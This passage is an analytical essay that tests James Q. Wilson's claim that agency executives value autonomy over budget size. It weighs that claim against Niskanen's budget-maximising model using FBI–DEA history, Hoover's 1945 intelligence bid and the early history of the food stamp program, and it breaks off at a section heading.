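# Wilson's claim that government agencies prize autonomy over size in contests for turf

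## What Wilson claimed and what would count against it

An agency's turf, or jurisdiction, is the set of tasks that others recognise as its own responsibility. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) notes that the US Congress set up 246 agencies between 1924 and 1973, many of them for new work, and also gave many tasks to existing agencies. Some of those existing agencies welcomed the work and others resisted it. James Q. Wilson (1931–2012), an American political scientist, argued that they differed because the people who run agencies care more about controlling their own work than about having a bigger organisation. In his view, they want tasks that suit what their staff already do and that no other agency performs, and they will often pass up money to avoid tasks that don't fit.

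The more familiar view is that bureaucrats try to expand their agencies. Ting traces the assumption that agencies maximise their budgets or their size to Gordon Tullock and William Niskanen. Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) described agencies as hierarchies with tangled incentives, in which, as Reason's *Reconstruction Mess* (2007) summarises it, information gets more distorted each time someone passes it along. Niskanen's 1971 model is more precise. As Friedman explains it in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, a bureaucrat's importance grows with the money he controls, so he wants as much of it as he can get. The legislature knows what each level of output is worth to it but not what that output costs, while the bureau knows both. So the bureau finds the largest output whose cost falls just short of its value to the legislature, exaggerates the cost of anything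 smaller, and gets the biggest budget the legislature would rationally approve. In this model, according to Miller and Moe, budgets and output both end up higher than is best for society.

### The 1978 statement

Wilson's view came partly from his work in the early 1970s as a consultant to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and an informal adviser to Clarence Kelley, who directed the FBI from 1973 to 1978. That work led to *The Investigators* (Wilson, 1978), a book on how the two agencies investigate cases and what constrains the people in charge of them. One chapter discusses what motivates FBI executives and government officials in general. The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* reproduces his answer, which was the "desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets, new powers, or additional employees". He called this the "dominant motive of public executives".

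Wilson defines an agency as autonomous to the extent that it can act without deferring to the overseers entitled to constrain it, such as a president, a congressional committee, or a court. Autonomy therefore comes in degrees, and an agency can be free of one overseer while another constrains it tightly.

Wilson used the word "dominant" to rank autonomy above money as a motive. He did not say that agency heads dislike money, so an executive who asks for a larger budget every year does not refute him. The ranking can be observed only when an executive has to give up some of one to get more of the other, which is why so much of the evidence for and against him comes from offers of new work with money attached.

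Wilson's claim is about the motives of "public executives". Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, quotes the same sentence but replaces those words with "bureaucracies" in square brackets, which broadens the claim. Wilson divided an agency's people into operators, who do the basic work, managers, who coordinate them, and executives, who look after the organisation's resources and defend it against outsiders. Guarding turf is the executives' job in this scheme, as The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) also describes it. Operators want a more modest kind of autonomy. Wilson wrote that a detective wants above all "to be left alone and to be backed up", but a detective doesn't negotiate with Congress over who gets which program. A claim about what executives want is also easier to check, because executives testify, write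 memos and lobby.

Wilson also thought that executives get autonomy by building up enough good will and prestige that attacking the agency would hurt its critics. If that is right, autonomy depends on reputation, and a sensible executive will be suspicious of any task that puts that reputation at risk, however well Congress funds the task.

### The "Turf" chapter of 1989

Wilson (1989) extended the argument from two investigative agencies to government as a whole. *Bureaucracy* runs to more than 400 pages and covers armies, the foreign service, the CIA, the Forest Service, the Postal Service, prisons and schools. Its general theme is that each agency develops its own culture around its critical tasks, the work its operators do day to day. Chapter 10, "Turf" (pages 179 to 195), is about what happens when someone proposes to change which tasks an agency has.

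That chapter's idea of autonomy owes a lot to the sociologist Philip Selznick. In *Leadership in administration* (1957), Selznick treated autonomy as the independence a group needs to develop and maintain an identity. Wilson kept both elements, making independence the outward side of autonomy and identity the inward side.

Autonomy has an outward side, jurisdiction, and an inward side, mission. A highly autonomous agency has, in words Ellison quotes from the chapter, "few or no bureaucratic rivals" and minimal political constraints from above. Its staff also agree on its central task and approve of it. By the end of the chapter, Wilson connects the two sides by arguing that a supportive constituency (the outside groups that care about the agency's work) and a coherent set of tasks are the basis for a "widely shared sense of mission".

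Exclusive jurisdiction and a clear mission usually go together, but not always. An agency might be offered a task that no other agency performs but that is unrelated to what its staff are good at. Taking it would leave the agency's jurisdiction as exclusive as before but make its mission less clear. Wilson doesn't say how agencies weigh the two, so his claim makes no firm prediction about such a case. Ellison defines autonomy as undisputed jurisdiction over a policy area, which leaves out mission, although he goes on to discuss mission as a separate factor.

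### How a new task can cost more than it brings

An invented case can help explain why an agency might refuse a funded program. Suppose an agency of engineers inspects dams. Nobody else does this work, one congressional committee supervises the agency, and the towns downstream are grateful. Congress offers the agency $50 million a year and 200 new posts to run a second program, which will pay grants to towns after floods.

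The agency now has a rival, because another department already makes grants to towns. That department had no interest in dams before, but it now has a reason to dispute the engineers' decisions about grants, and at the next reorganisation it may well argue that the dams belong with it too.

The agency also has a new overseer in the committee that handles disaster relief. The committee will want hearings and reports, and at those hearings it can also ask the agency's head about dams. Ellison argues against the empire-building school that when legislators give an agency new responsibilities, they also give it more political and public groups to answer to. Even the Environmental Protection Agency, he notes, draws in new interest groups each time it expands what it regulates.

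Grants will also divide the towns, which used to agree that dam inspections were a good thing. They will disagree about who deserves the money, and every award will disappoint several applicants. Some of the towns that used to defend the agency together now complain about it, which makes it easier to attack.

The 200 newcomers are grant officers, whose training and ideas about good work differ from the engineers'. Sooner or later one of them will be up for a senior post, and the staff will then have to consider what the agency is for, which nobody had needed to ask before. The engineers know how dams fail but not how grant programs fail, so when a fraud comes to light it will probably surprise them, and newspapers will report it under the agency's name rather than the program's.

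The agency loses overall. The $50 million is for grants, so the inspectors get none of it, but the hostile committee and the fraud scandal hurt everyone, inspectors included. This reasoning is weaker if the agency has some leeway in how it spreads money across its tasks, as agencies often do. If the agency's head can quietly move grant money into dam inspection, the offer looks much better. Ting builds a formal model on that assumption, and also asks why a legislature that wanted the task done would not just pay enough for it.

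### The working rules

Wilson turned the argument into advice that an executive could follow. In paraphrase, the chapter's rules are these:

1. Look for tasks that no other agency is performing.
2. Fight any organisation that tries to take over tasks you already perform.
3. Stay away from tasks that differ much from the ones at the heart of your mission.
4. Be wary of joint ventures with other agencies.
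5. Avoid tasks that will divide your constituency or turn part of it hostile.
6. Avoid the kinds of trouble that earlier scandals have taught the agency to fear.

The last rule concerns what Wilson calls "learned vulnerabilities". An agency that has once suffered publicly for a certain kind of act will go to great lengths not to repeat it, and its executives will turn down work that might lead to it again.

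Rules 1 and 2 do not distinguish Wilson's view from Niskanen's, because an empire builder would also seek unclaimed work and defend what he has. If agencies were only ever observed taking on tasks and repelling rivals, the budget-maximising view would explain their behaviour just as well and more simply. The other four rules do distinguish the two views, because each requires an executive to refuse something that might have made the agency larger.

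Even what looks like plain turf-guarding can be about money. *Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016) quotes at length an example from *The Investigators*. The DEA divided the money for its drug investigations among its regions according to their past arrests, with more for the more significant ones. A network might bring heroin from Mexico to Detroit, where someone cuts it and sends it on to Boston or New York. Six regions would have an interest in that case and could help each other, but a regional director who shared an informant would also share the credit and the resources that people believed came with it. So agents kept their leads to themselves and arrested street dealers, although most of them would have preferred the bigger cases. When the DEA then set up task forces across regions, regional offices were reluctant to lend them their best agents.

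The directors were protecting their share of a budget, though the dispute looks like a typical contest for turf. The regions belonged to a single agency, so the case does not bear directly on a claim about agency heads. But it does show that a refusal to share is not evidence for autonomy over size unless we know what the directors would have lost by sharing.

### The charge of circularity

A more serious difficulty is that the claim may be too easy to confirm. An observer can say that an agency head who refuses a task is protecting autonomy, and that one who accepts it is doing the same by keeping a rival out. If the observer infers the motive from whatever the agency did, no case could count against Wilson's claim.

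Ellison lists three signs of an autonomous agency: it avoids control by elected officials, resists predation by other agencies, and avoids unwanted functions. But the desire for autonomy is supposed to explain, among other things, why agencies avoid unwanted functions. If avoiding them also counts as a sign of autonomy, an agency's refusal of a task is both evidence of autonomy and an effect of it.

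Ellison's treatment of the Army Corps of Engineers has the same problem. After the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the Corps took on environmental goals, reorganised to meet them, reported on its environmental work and let citizens take part in its decisions. Its critical task, developing water resources, did not change. Drawing on a 1979 study by Mazmanian and Nienaber, Ellison concludes that the Corps acted to maintain its autonomy in changed circumstances, not out of any deep concern for wildlife. That may well be true. The Corps could hardly have ignored the statute. But the argument counts accepting an outside goal as defending autonomy in this case and refusing one as defending it in others. Ellison gives no evidence about motive that would distinguish the Corps from an agency that had simply obeyed the law.

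Journalists stretch the idea further. The New York Sun recommends Wilson's theory because it might explain both the FBI's leaks about Hillary Clinton in 2016 and its reaction to President Trump in the two years after. This should worry the theory's supporters a little, because if the theory fits whatever the FBI does to either party's candidate, it is hard to test.

The charge of circularity applies less to Wilson than to some writers who use his work, because his definition of autonomy does not mention behaviour. An outsider can count an agency's rivals and overseers before the agency responds to anything. The way to avoid circularity is to establish how much autonomy an agency has, and how much a given task would add or remove, before looking at what its executives did.

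### Measuring autonomy

*Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, by the political scientists Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, is the fullest attempt to measure autonomy. It divides autonomy into two necessary parts. The first is independent goal formation, which means that the agency arrives at its aims by its own process and that its members broadly share them. The second is policy capacity, which means that the agency has the resources to act on its aims and that outsiders cannot easily veto its actions, reverse them afterwards, or punish it for them. Shared aims are close to the sense of mission in Wilson's account of autonomy, and freedom from veto, reversal and punishment is close to his minimum of constraint.

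They propose measures for each part. Shared aims could be measured by surveys that ask staff whether the agency has a mission, by how long people stay, and by whether leaders rise from within or are political appointees. Freedom from constraint could be measured by how often courts or legislators overturn the agency's policies, how large its oversight committees are, and how many other bodies have overlapping missions. They agree with Wilson that overlap reduces autonomy. An agency that is the only actor in its field is harder to overrule because its overseers have no alternative policy to turn to.

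Caughey and colleagues count money, staff and legal powers towards autonomy, which makes it hard to test Wilson's claim with their measure. Their indicators of autonomy include total budget, the share of budget requests that the legislature grants, and numbers of staff. This is reasonable, because an agency with no funds cannot do what it wants, however little anyone interferes. But if size is a component of autonomy, Wilson's claim no longer compares two separate things, and an executive who seeks a bigger budget is also seeking autonomy. Legal powers raise the same problem. Wilson listed "new powers" among the things executives care less about, yet Caughey and colleagues count a broad legal mandate as a resource that autonomy requires. A test of Wilson's claim has to leave money, staff and formal powers out of the measure of autonomy and record them separately.

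The other concerns overseers. Wilson thinks each additional overseer leaves an agency worse off. Caughey and colleagues think having more overseers may protect an agency, because it is harder for them to overrule it when they must first agree on what to do instead. Both effects seem plausible. A second committee means more hearings, but it also lets an executive play one committee off against the other. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether each committee can hurt the agency alone, for instance by cutting its funds, or needs the other's consent. It would therefore be unwise to count every new overseer as a loss.

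They also point to a problem with the evidence. If Congress never reverses an agency's decisions, the agency may be so independent that Congress cannot overrule it, or so obedient that Congress never needs to. The record looks the same in both cases, because threats of punishment that work never have to be carried out. Long quiet periods are therefore weak evidence of either. They suggest looking for moments when the agency and an overseer visibly want different things. A proposal to give an agency a task it didn't ask for is often such a moment.

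### Four questions for every case

A fair test requires asking the same questions about each case and answering the first three from facts that predate the agency's response.

An agency's refusal of a task supports Wilson's claim only if accepting the task would have made the agency larger. Size here means budget, staff and formal powers taken together. If a task came with none of these, an agency that wanted to grow would refuse it too.

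One question is whether the task was near the agency's core mission, the central task that staff see as the agency's reason for existing. The best evidence of that mission is what the agency trained and promoted people to do before the proposal arrived, because executives who want to be rid of a task can always claim afterward that it was outside the mission.

An agency had exclusive control of a task if no rival agency performed or claimed it. If two or more agencies were responsible for the task at once, it was shared, and it also matters which overseers came with the partner agency.

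An agency's executives may seek a task by proposing it or lobbying for it, or accept it without much effort either way. They may also resist it by arguing, delaying or doing the work half-heartedly, or fight it by enlisting allies in Congress or outside government to stop it. Acceptance under a direct order is weak evidence for or against Wilson's claim.

With those answers in hand the two views come apart in some situations and not in others.

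| The proposal | A budget maximiser would | Wilson's executive would |
|---|---|---|
| More size, near the core mission, exclusive | seek it | seek it |
| More size, far from the core mission | seek it | resist or fight it |
| More size, near the core mission, shared | seek it | hesitate, and press for sole control |
| No gain in size or a loss, near the core mission, exclusive | decline it | seek it |

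The top row does not test Wilson's claim. It would count against Wilson if an executive pursued a foreign task for the money, or gave up sole control of core work in return for a larger budget. It would also count against him, though less heavily, if an executive volunteered to share a core task, because an executive can follow the advice to "be wary" and still agree to share.

Inertia could also explain the refusals in the second row. The policy consultant who writes as davekasten reads *Bureaucracy* as saying that agencies mostly want to go on doing what they already do. Such an agency would turn down unfamiliar work whether or not it cared about independence. But it would not look for new work, and it would have no special objection to other agencies sharing the work it already had. So the last two rows of the table, which get much less attention than the famous refusals, are the ones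 that can distinguish a desire for autonomy from inertia.

Wilson said he had "grave doubts" that anything deserving the name of organisation theory would ever exist, and he offered tendencies, not laws, so one agency that takes on a program outside its mission for the money does not refute him. A list of agencies that turned down money cannot prove him right either, particularly if somebody compiled it because the refusals were surprising. It shows that executives sometimes put autonomy first, but Wilson said the motive was dominant. To support that, the refusals have to outweigh the cases in which an agency in the same position took the money.

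## The FBI: refusing drug cases, seeking foreign intelligence

J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, kept his agents out of narcotics for his whole career and out of organised crime for much of it. These refusals are among Wilson's best-known examples of an executive who puts autonomy first. But in 1945 Hoover asked for the job of gathering intelligence all over the world, which looks more like empire-building.

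Wilson had observed the bureau closely before he published his claim, so Hoover's refusals helped to suggest the theory and are a weak test of it. The bureau's later dealings with the DEA are a better test because they produced internal papers about what the FBI wanted, and because the main decision came in 1982, four years after *The Investigators*.

### Why Hoover stayed out of narcotics

Other agencies did the federal government's drug work throughout Hoover's time. A 1977 FBI staff study, which the FBI (1981) later summarised for one of its officials, includes a short history of this work. The Treasury ran nearly all drug enforcement until 1965, from 1930 mainly through its Bureau of Narcotics. A second drug bureau was then created in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. A reorganisation in 1968 merged the two into a new bureau in the Department of Justice, Hoover's own department,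 but he still did not take on the work. President Nixon created the DEA from that bureau and several smaller offices in 1973, the year after Hoover died.

Hoover passed up a fair amount of growth. In 1977 the FBI had 8,333 special agents and the DEA had 2,016, so absorbing all the drug agents would have enlarged the FBI's force by almost a quarter. The drug agencies were smaller in Hoover's day, so he passed up at most that much growth.

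In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson explained the refusal by the nature of drug cases. In a kidnapping, a family reports the crime, witnesses talk to agents, and the case ends when the agents find the victim and the kidnapper. Nobody reports a drug sale, because both parties want to hide it. To learn of one, an agent has to pay an informant, who is often a criminal, or pose as a buyer with government cash. Some agents who handle drugs and money out of their supervisors' sight will keep some for themselves. Arresting a dealer also doesn't end the problem, because another dealer soon takes over the trade.

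Hoover had built the bureau's prestige on honest agents and solved cases, and drug cases threatened both. In 1978, Wilson had already traced the policy of refusing them to Hoover's wish to keep his men from temptation. He also contrasted FBI agents, who investigated crimes that had already happened, with the DEA's undercover agents, who often instigated the drug purchase that led to the arrest.

The difference in method seems to have been real and not just an excuse. *FBI-DEA Task Forces* (1982), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined joint task forces on which agents from both agencies worked in the late 1970s. The only technique that FBI agents used heavily and DEA agents rarely used was the interview, which helps solve crimes such as kidnapping. DEA agents thought that interviews did more harm than good in drug cases. One supervisor had heard that a suspected trafficker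 learned of the investigation from an associate whom the FBI had interviewed.

A budget maximiser might have made the same choice as Hoover, however. If Congress funded the bureau generously because it admired it, a corruption scandal would have reduced the bureau's budget as well as its independence. Turning down several hundred narcotics agents could then have been a way to protect several thousand others. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know whether Hoover would have refused the work even with the rest of his budget guaranteed, and it is hard to think of a document that would show that.

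Still, the four test questions have fairly clear answers. Taking on narcotics cases would have made the FBI bigger, the work was far from what the bureau trained people to do, rival agencies already did it, and Hoover resisted it. Wilson's theory and inertia both predict that resistance, while Niskanen's theory, at least in its simple form, doesn't.

### Organised crime and the shifting core mission

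Hoover's avoidance of organised crime is harder to interpret. In the early 1950s a Senate committee under Estes Kefauver promoted the idea that a centralised Mafia, imported from abroad, controlled organised crime in America. Hoover testified that organised crime was home-grown and depended far more on local corruption than on any national conspiracy. If he was right, it was mostly a job for local police. That conclusion also suited his view of the bureau's interests, so his testimony can't show whether that view or his view of the facts came first.

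Historians disagree about how far to blame Hoover. In his history of the bureau, Jeffreys-Jones places him among the many who denied that the Mafia existed. The book's reviewer in Reviews in History calls Hoover's testimony plausible. Jeffreys-Jones thinks disbelief inside the bureau should have ended in 1957, when police broke up a meeting of Mafiosi at Apalachin, in upstate New York.

Wilson noted that the FBI long preferred "gangster" cases to syndicate crime, which suggests that the policy rested on more than a mistaken belief. Agents can catch a gang of bank robbers and close the file, but a syndicate replaces the people it loses, and agents need informants to identify its members.

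The FBI later stopped refusing drug cases. Rudolph Giuliani, then a senior Justice Department official, argued for giving it these cases partly because it had 20 years of experience against organised crime. The President's Commission on Organized Crime's *America's Habit* (1986) quotes his argument. The 20-year figure would date the start of the bureau's serious work on organised crime to the early 1960s. By 1977 the bureau's own study team listed its organised-crime informants among the assets it could bring to drug enforcement, although reliance on informants had once been a reason to avoid drug cases.

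A task can move into an agency's core mission, and reputation can push an agency towards a task as well as away from it. After Apalachin, staying out of organized crime cases began to look worse for the FBI than taking them on. Wilson's theory can accommodate this reversal, since it makes autonomy depend on good will and prestige, but no one could have used it in 1951 to predict how long Hoover would hold out. Testing the theory on the FBI of 1977 therefore requires a fresh judgment about whether drug cases fit its core mission. By then, large drug conspiracies were much closer to its ordinary work than street sales had ever been.

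### What the FBI asked for in 1977

Early in 1977 Attorney General Griffin Bell asked FBI director Clarence Kelley to study whether the bureau could take over drug enforcement from DEA. An all-FBI team visited DEA offices in the United States and abroad and reported that June. Bell was in effect asking the FBI whether it would like to absorb a smaller rival, and an agency trying to maximise its budget would have wanted everything the rival had.

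The team wanted the criminal investigations. It recommended that the State Department handle efforts to stop farmers abroad from growing drug crops. It wanted some other agency to regulate the companies that made legal drugs, because it thought this work conflicted with enforcing criminal law. It proposed giving border control to a single agency that did no investigating. It also regarded the DEA's investigations abroad as loosely controlled and therefore likely to cause controversy, a concern close to Wilson's advice about avoiding trouble.

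The team set strict conditions on the part it did want. The FBI would keep its own management and procedures, and DEA would cease to exist as a separate operation, because keeping it intact inside the FBI "would serve only a cosmetic purpose". DEA agents would train as FBI agents, and FBI agents would learn narcotics work. Any job losses would fall on DEA as the "losing" agency.

Kelley showed even less interest in size in his covering letter. He urged Bell to consider other arrangements, including no merger at all, and advised against giving DEA's intelligence work abroad to the FBI in any case. One option was a single border agency that would also take over that work and drug interdiction. The FBI would then handle domestic drug cases, concentrating on conspiracies as it already did with organised crime and white-collar crime. Kelley wrote that under this plan the FBI would need relatively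 few of DEA's people, and most could go to the border agency.

Kelley's letter is the best evidence for Wilson in the drug story. As head of the FBI, Kelley had a chance to claim the DEA's whole staff, but he suggested taking the cases that suited his agents and leaving most of the staff to somebody else. The study team was less restrained and told Bell that the FBI would expect to take on most DEA employees, at all grades, though not many of the top managers. So the bureau's officials did care about size, but they considered which tasks suited the FBI before they considered how many people it would gain.

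One caution is that Wilson had been Kelley's informal adviser. Perhaps the director behaved like Wilson's executive partly because he had talked to Wilson.

Peter Bensinger, who ran DEA, objected strongly to the proposed takeover of his agency. His staff and the FBI's team met in July 1977 and could not agree on four matters, including whether one agency should combine enforcement with regulation and crop control, and who should lose their jobs. Bensinger argued that separating regulation from enforcement would put more diverted legal drugs on the street. His opposition can't show whether DEA valued autonomy over size, because the agency would have lost its staff, money and independence together.

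### The task forces of 1977 to 1979

According to GAO, DEA proposed joint task forces as the alternative, and Bell accepted. The task forces opened in September 1977 in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, with each agency assigning a total of 21 agents across the three cities. They were supposed to go after organised-crime figures who dealt drugs on a large scale. FBI agents would trace the money, and DEA agents would contribute their knowledge of the drug trade.

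DEA's regional intelligence units drew up lists of possible targets, and local managers from the two agencies chose from them together. Neither agency had much reason to hand over a good case that it could make alone, so the task forces got suspects investigators knew little about. An FBI supervisor said DEA had pursued one of them for nearly 30 years without success. FBI supervisors in all three cities believed DEA had deliberately chosen impossible targets to make the experiment fail.

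A memorandum in the FBI files describes work on the New York task force, though only from the FBI's side. DEA promoted its agents largely on how many arrests they made and how much they seized, so long investigations did little for their careers. In one case, agents spent some time finding out which Manhattan apartment a suspect was visiting, then set up a post to watch it. On the first night, the DEA supervisor had the suspect stopped outside the door. Another time, when an FBI agent had to testify in Pittsburgh in an unrelated case, a DEA agent went along, apparently for fear that his colleague would scoop him. Wilson had found the same incentives among DEA's own regions, and here they affected relations between two agencies.

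After about six months, the agencies replaced five of the six supervisors. Relations improved, but results in Chicago and New York did not, and the department ended the program in August 1979. GAO estimated the cost at $4.6 million. It couldn't check the agencies' figures, partly because FBI officials refused to open their case files. By the end, agents on each side thought the other side's contribution was unnecessary.

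Los Angeles was the exception. Its task force survived because it was making cases, which its supervisor attributed to greater freedom to follow leads and choose targets. A joint venture could therefore work when it had some independence from both parent agencies. This qualifies Wilson's warning against joint ventures, although one city out of three is limited evidence.

### The 1982 decision and its results

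Attorney General William French Smith took up the question again in June 1981. He appointed a committee of senior Justice Department officials under Giuliani, which advised against a full merger for the time being. On 21 January 1982 Smith gave the FBI concurrent jurisdiction over drug offences, so it could investigate them alongside DEA. He also ordered DEA's head to report to him through the FBI director, William Webster.

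DEA's leadership could not repeat Bensinger's fight of 1977, because Francis Mullen, an FBI agent, had already become its acting head in 1981. According to DEA's official history (DEA, 2026), several DEA executives had to move to make room for FBI agents in management. Mullen eliminated the regional structure and made the field divisions report directly to headquarters, as the FBI's did. He also required new agents to have college degrees and abolished arrest quotas in favour of pursuing major traffickers. Because the quotas had shaped agents' work for years, abolishing them changed the agency's mission as well as its organisation.

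DEA was subordinate to the FBI only on paper. GAO (1990) found that DEA's head kept reporting directly to the attorney general and that this part of the 1982 order "was never followed". The FBI director heard about changes in DEA's policy but took no part in its operations. In Wilson's terms, DEA gained a rival and kept its old overseer, while outsiders working inside the agency changed its idea of good work.

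The FBI's drug caseload rose quickly. Smith (1983), in *Remarks of William French Smith on March 21, 1983 at FBI/DEA*, told a conference of the two agencies that the bureau was involved in more than 1,200 drug investigations, up from a handful before the order. According to DEA's history, the reorganisation raised the number of agents available for drug work from 1,900 to almost 10,000, but that counts practically the whole FBI. GAO gives a more realistic figure for June 1989, when the FBI had 9,606 agents and their recorded hours on drug cases amounted to the work of 1,566 of them.

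Those numbers help in judging whether the bureau took drug cases in order to grow. Between 1977 and 1989 it added 1,273 agents, fewer than were working on drugs in 1989. Even if every additional agent had gone to drug cases, the bureau would have had to move some existing agents to them. Its drug program cost $129.2 million in 1989, about 9 per cent of its budget, and some of that may have been money it would otherwise have spent on other crimes. The new jurisdiction probably brought some growth, but less than the size of the drug program suggests.

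The two agencies then worked largely separately on the drug cases they were supposed to share. Joint investigations made up about 6 per cent of DEA's cases in 1987 and 1988 and about 16 per cent of the FBI's drug cases, and officials on both sides told GAO they were generally satisfied with that level. DEA arrested minor dealers and tried to turn them into informants against their bosses. The FBI preferred to watch an organisation until it could arrest all the leaders at once, and it measured success by the number of organisations dismantled. The FBI would not give DEA access to its two main intelligence systems. DEA remained the sole American contact for foreign drug police everywhere except Italy and Canada.

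The FBI kept pressing for more control. In 1984 its director asked for a joint committee to integrate functions of the FBI and the DEA, partly with a merger in mind. The committee began 56 projects and carried out nine, such as sharing the training academy at Quantico. In 1987 the attorney general rejected a merger. FBI officials still told GAO that their agency was the logical choice if the country wanted only one drug agency. Some DEA officials said the FBI would neglect drugs because it had so many other duties.

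The FBI's acceptance of drug work in 1982 is weak evidence because Smith ordered it. The bureau's conduct before and after the order is better evidence. By then, drug work would enlarge the bureau and was fairly close to its core mission, but the FBI would have to share it. Wilson predicts that an agency facing such a task will hesitate and push for sole control. The FBI certainly did push for sole control, but Niskanen's bureaucrat would also have wanted to absorb the DEA. The tasks and people that Kelley was willing to leave behind in 1977 therefore matter more than the later merger talks.

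### The plan for worldwide intelligence

Hoover himself had sought new territory much earlier. In 1940 President Roosevelt gave the FBI responsibility for intelligence and counterintelligence throughout the Western Hemisphere, and Hoover set up the Special Intelligence Service (SIS), the country's first foreign intelligence bureaucracy. Its agents worked undercover in Central and South America, and later also as "legal attachés" at American missions. They gathered political, economic, financial and industrial information at the State Department's request.

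Foreign intelligence was very different from investigating bank robberies, but by 1945 the bureau had five years of experience in it and nine years in domestic intelligence. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of the 1970s into the intelligence agencies, found a file memorandum in which Hoover recorded a conversation with Roosevelt in August 1936. By his account, the president wanted a systematic picture of Fascist and Communist activity in the United States.

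The rival was William Donovan, who led the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime agency that ran spies in other parts of the world. On 18 November 1944 he sent Roosevelt a proposal for a peacetime intelligence service. According to the State Department's *Introduction* to its documents on the period, the service's director would have full authority in intelligence matters, subject only to the president's control. Someone leaked the proposal, and American Heritage reprints part of the resulting newspaper story, which warned that the new service would supersede all existing federal police and intelligence units, including the FBI.

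Hoover responded with a plan of his own, which Attorney General Tom Clark passed to President Truman in the autumn of 1945. It would have extended the Latin American system to every country, with FBI agents handling civil intelligence alongside the army's and navy's own officers. Hoover argued that foreign and domestic civil intelligence were a single field because movements such as the Communist Party took direction from abroad. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (Hoover)*, he also warned Clark that Donovan wanted to preserve his "dynasty" by continuing OSS under another name and had already chosen a successor to run it.

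Truman declined. In January 1946 he set up the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA the following year, and the FBI lost its intelligence role in Latin America as well.

The answers to the four questions fit Wilson's claim poorly. The plan would have made the FBI much larger. Hunting foreign agents was close to the bureau's existing work, but economic and political reporting for diplomats was not. The army, the navy and OSS were all working in foreign intelligence too. If Wilson is right, an executive in that position should at least have hesitated, but Hoover lobbied hard for the plan.

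Wilson's defenders can reply that Hoover's bid was defensive. Donovan's plan came first, and if the newspapers had described it correctly, it threatened the FBI's position at home as well as abroad. An executive who fights off such a threat by claiming the disputed work himself is following Wilson's second rule, to resist organisations that want your tasks. Hoover's plan also supports this reading because it would have kept the army and navy in intelligence, each in its own field, and given the FBI sole charge of civil intelligence.

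This defence is too broad. Hoover could have protected the FBI's domestic work by asking Truman to keep any new service out of the United States. He did not need offices in every capital for that, unless he sincerely believed that foreign and domestic work were inseparable. He might have believed it, but the belief also justified the largest possible expansion.

Evidence that Hoover was trying to expand beyond the hemisphere before November 1944 would show that he was not just reacting to Donovan. It would help even more to know what he would have settled for. An offer of money and posts inside a service that somebody else directed, or of sole charge of a smaller field, would have shown whether he cared more about size or autonomy. After he lost, he withdrew his agents from Latin America sooner than the State Department wanted and did not try to stay as a junior partner, which suggests that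 he prized autonomy. But Truman had already decided to take the work away, so by leaving early Hoover gave up only a little time.

The episode therefore counts more against the working rules than against the ranking of motives. The executive eagerly entered a crowded field, but this cannot show that he valued size above autonomy, because the plan offered him both.

### Secrecy and the FBI after Hoover

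SIS agents worked undercover, paid informants and spent government money far from any supervisor, which is what Hoover is supposed to have feared about narcotics work. The newspaper story about Donovan's plan also dwelt on secret funds for "bribery and luxury living". If the risk of corruption had been enough by itself to make Hoover refuse drug cases, he should not have wanted foreign intelligence work either.

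A likely explanation is that failures in intelligence were much easier to hide. Drug cases end in open court, where a defence lawyer can question the informant, and everyone can see that drugs are still on sale. Few outsiders could tell whether an agent in Buenos Aires was effective. Roberts (2009) argues in *How Security Agencies Control Change* that the FBI and the CIA gain autonomy when they perform tasks so urgent, secretive or forceful that the law cannot anticipate them. On that view, foreign intelligence would have added to Hoover's independence, whereas narcotics put it at risk. Considering how well outsiders can see the results of a task improves on Wilson's rules, which mostly concern whether the task fits the agency and whether the agency has rivals for it.

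Roberts's main evidence comes from after Hoover's time. Following the attacks of 11 September 2001, politicians wanted the FBI to remake itself as a counterterrorism agency. The bureau resisted changing to the extent they wanted, which Roberts attributes to concern for its long-term responsibilities. The staffing figures he cites are consistent with a slow response. The number of intelligence employees rose by about 15 per cent, from 1,013 in the 2001 fiscal year to 1,164 in early 2004. The number of language specialists rose from 390 to 411.

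Slow hiring might reflect a shortage of qualified people as much as a reluctance to change. The longer trend weakens the idea that the bureau refuses intelligence work, since its intelligence staff grew from 224 to 1,027 between 1992 and 2000. The FBI also took over some investigations of terrorist financing from the Customs Service, under an agreement that the White House negotiated. Its agents already knew how to trace money through bank records. The bureau seems to have accepted the parts of counterterrorism that resembled its existing cases, much as Kelley had proposed to do with drugs.

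The CIA had more secrecy than the FBI but, in Roberts's judgement, less true autonomy. Its control of information and covert operations helped it hold off major reorganisation, despite a broad consensus for it. But much of its work was administrative and analytical, which kept its staff from developing a coherent, shared view of the agency's purpose.

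## Food stamps and disability insurance: large programs that agencies did not want

Hoover passed up at most a quarter more agents by refusing drug cases. Two of Wilson's other examples involve much more money. In *Bureaucracy*, he reports that the Department of Agriculture was willing to give up food stamps, the vouchers that poor households used to buy groceries (pages 108–109, 180 and 182). He also describes how the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement pensions, suffered once it had to decide who was too disabled to work (page 100). If executives mainly want size, they should be very reluctant to give up programs like these.

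### From surplus crops to welfare

Food aid began as farm policy. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration had piglets slaughtered to raise farm prices while many Americans were hungry. After an outcry, it agreed to buy surplus food for the unemployed. As Roth explains in *Food Stamps*, a 1935 law gave the Department of Agriculture 30 per cent of customs receipts to buy surplus crops, on condition that distributing them helped the farm economy. The first food stamp program, from 1939 to 1943, also tied food aid to farm surpluses. A household received 50 cents' worth of free blue stamps for every dollar of orange stamps it bought, and could spend the blue stamps only on foods that the secretary of agriculture had declared surplus.

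The Food Stamp Act of 1964 ended that link to surpluses, made the program permanent and gave it a second aim, better nutrition for poor households. The program then came to resemble an income benefit. Reforms announced in December 1969 raised allotments across the country and limited what most households paid for stamps to a quarter of their income. The number of recipients rose from 4.3 million in 1970 to 9.4 million in 1971, and a recession took it above 19 million by May 1975. By then the department had no surpluses to dispose of, and it was still running a food aid program that had moved far from its core mission.

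### Butz's offer

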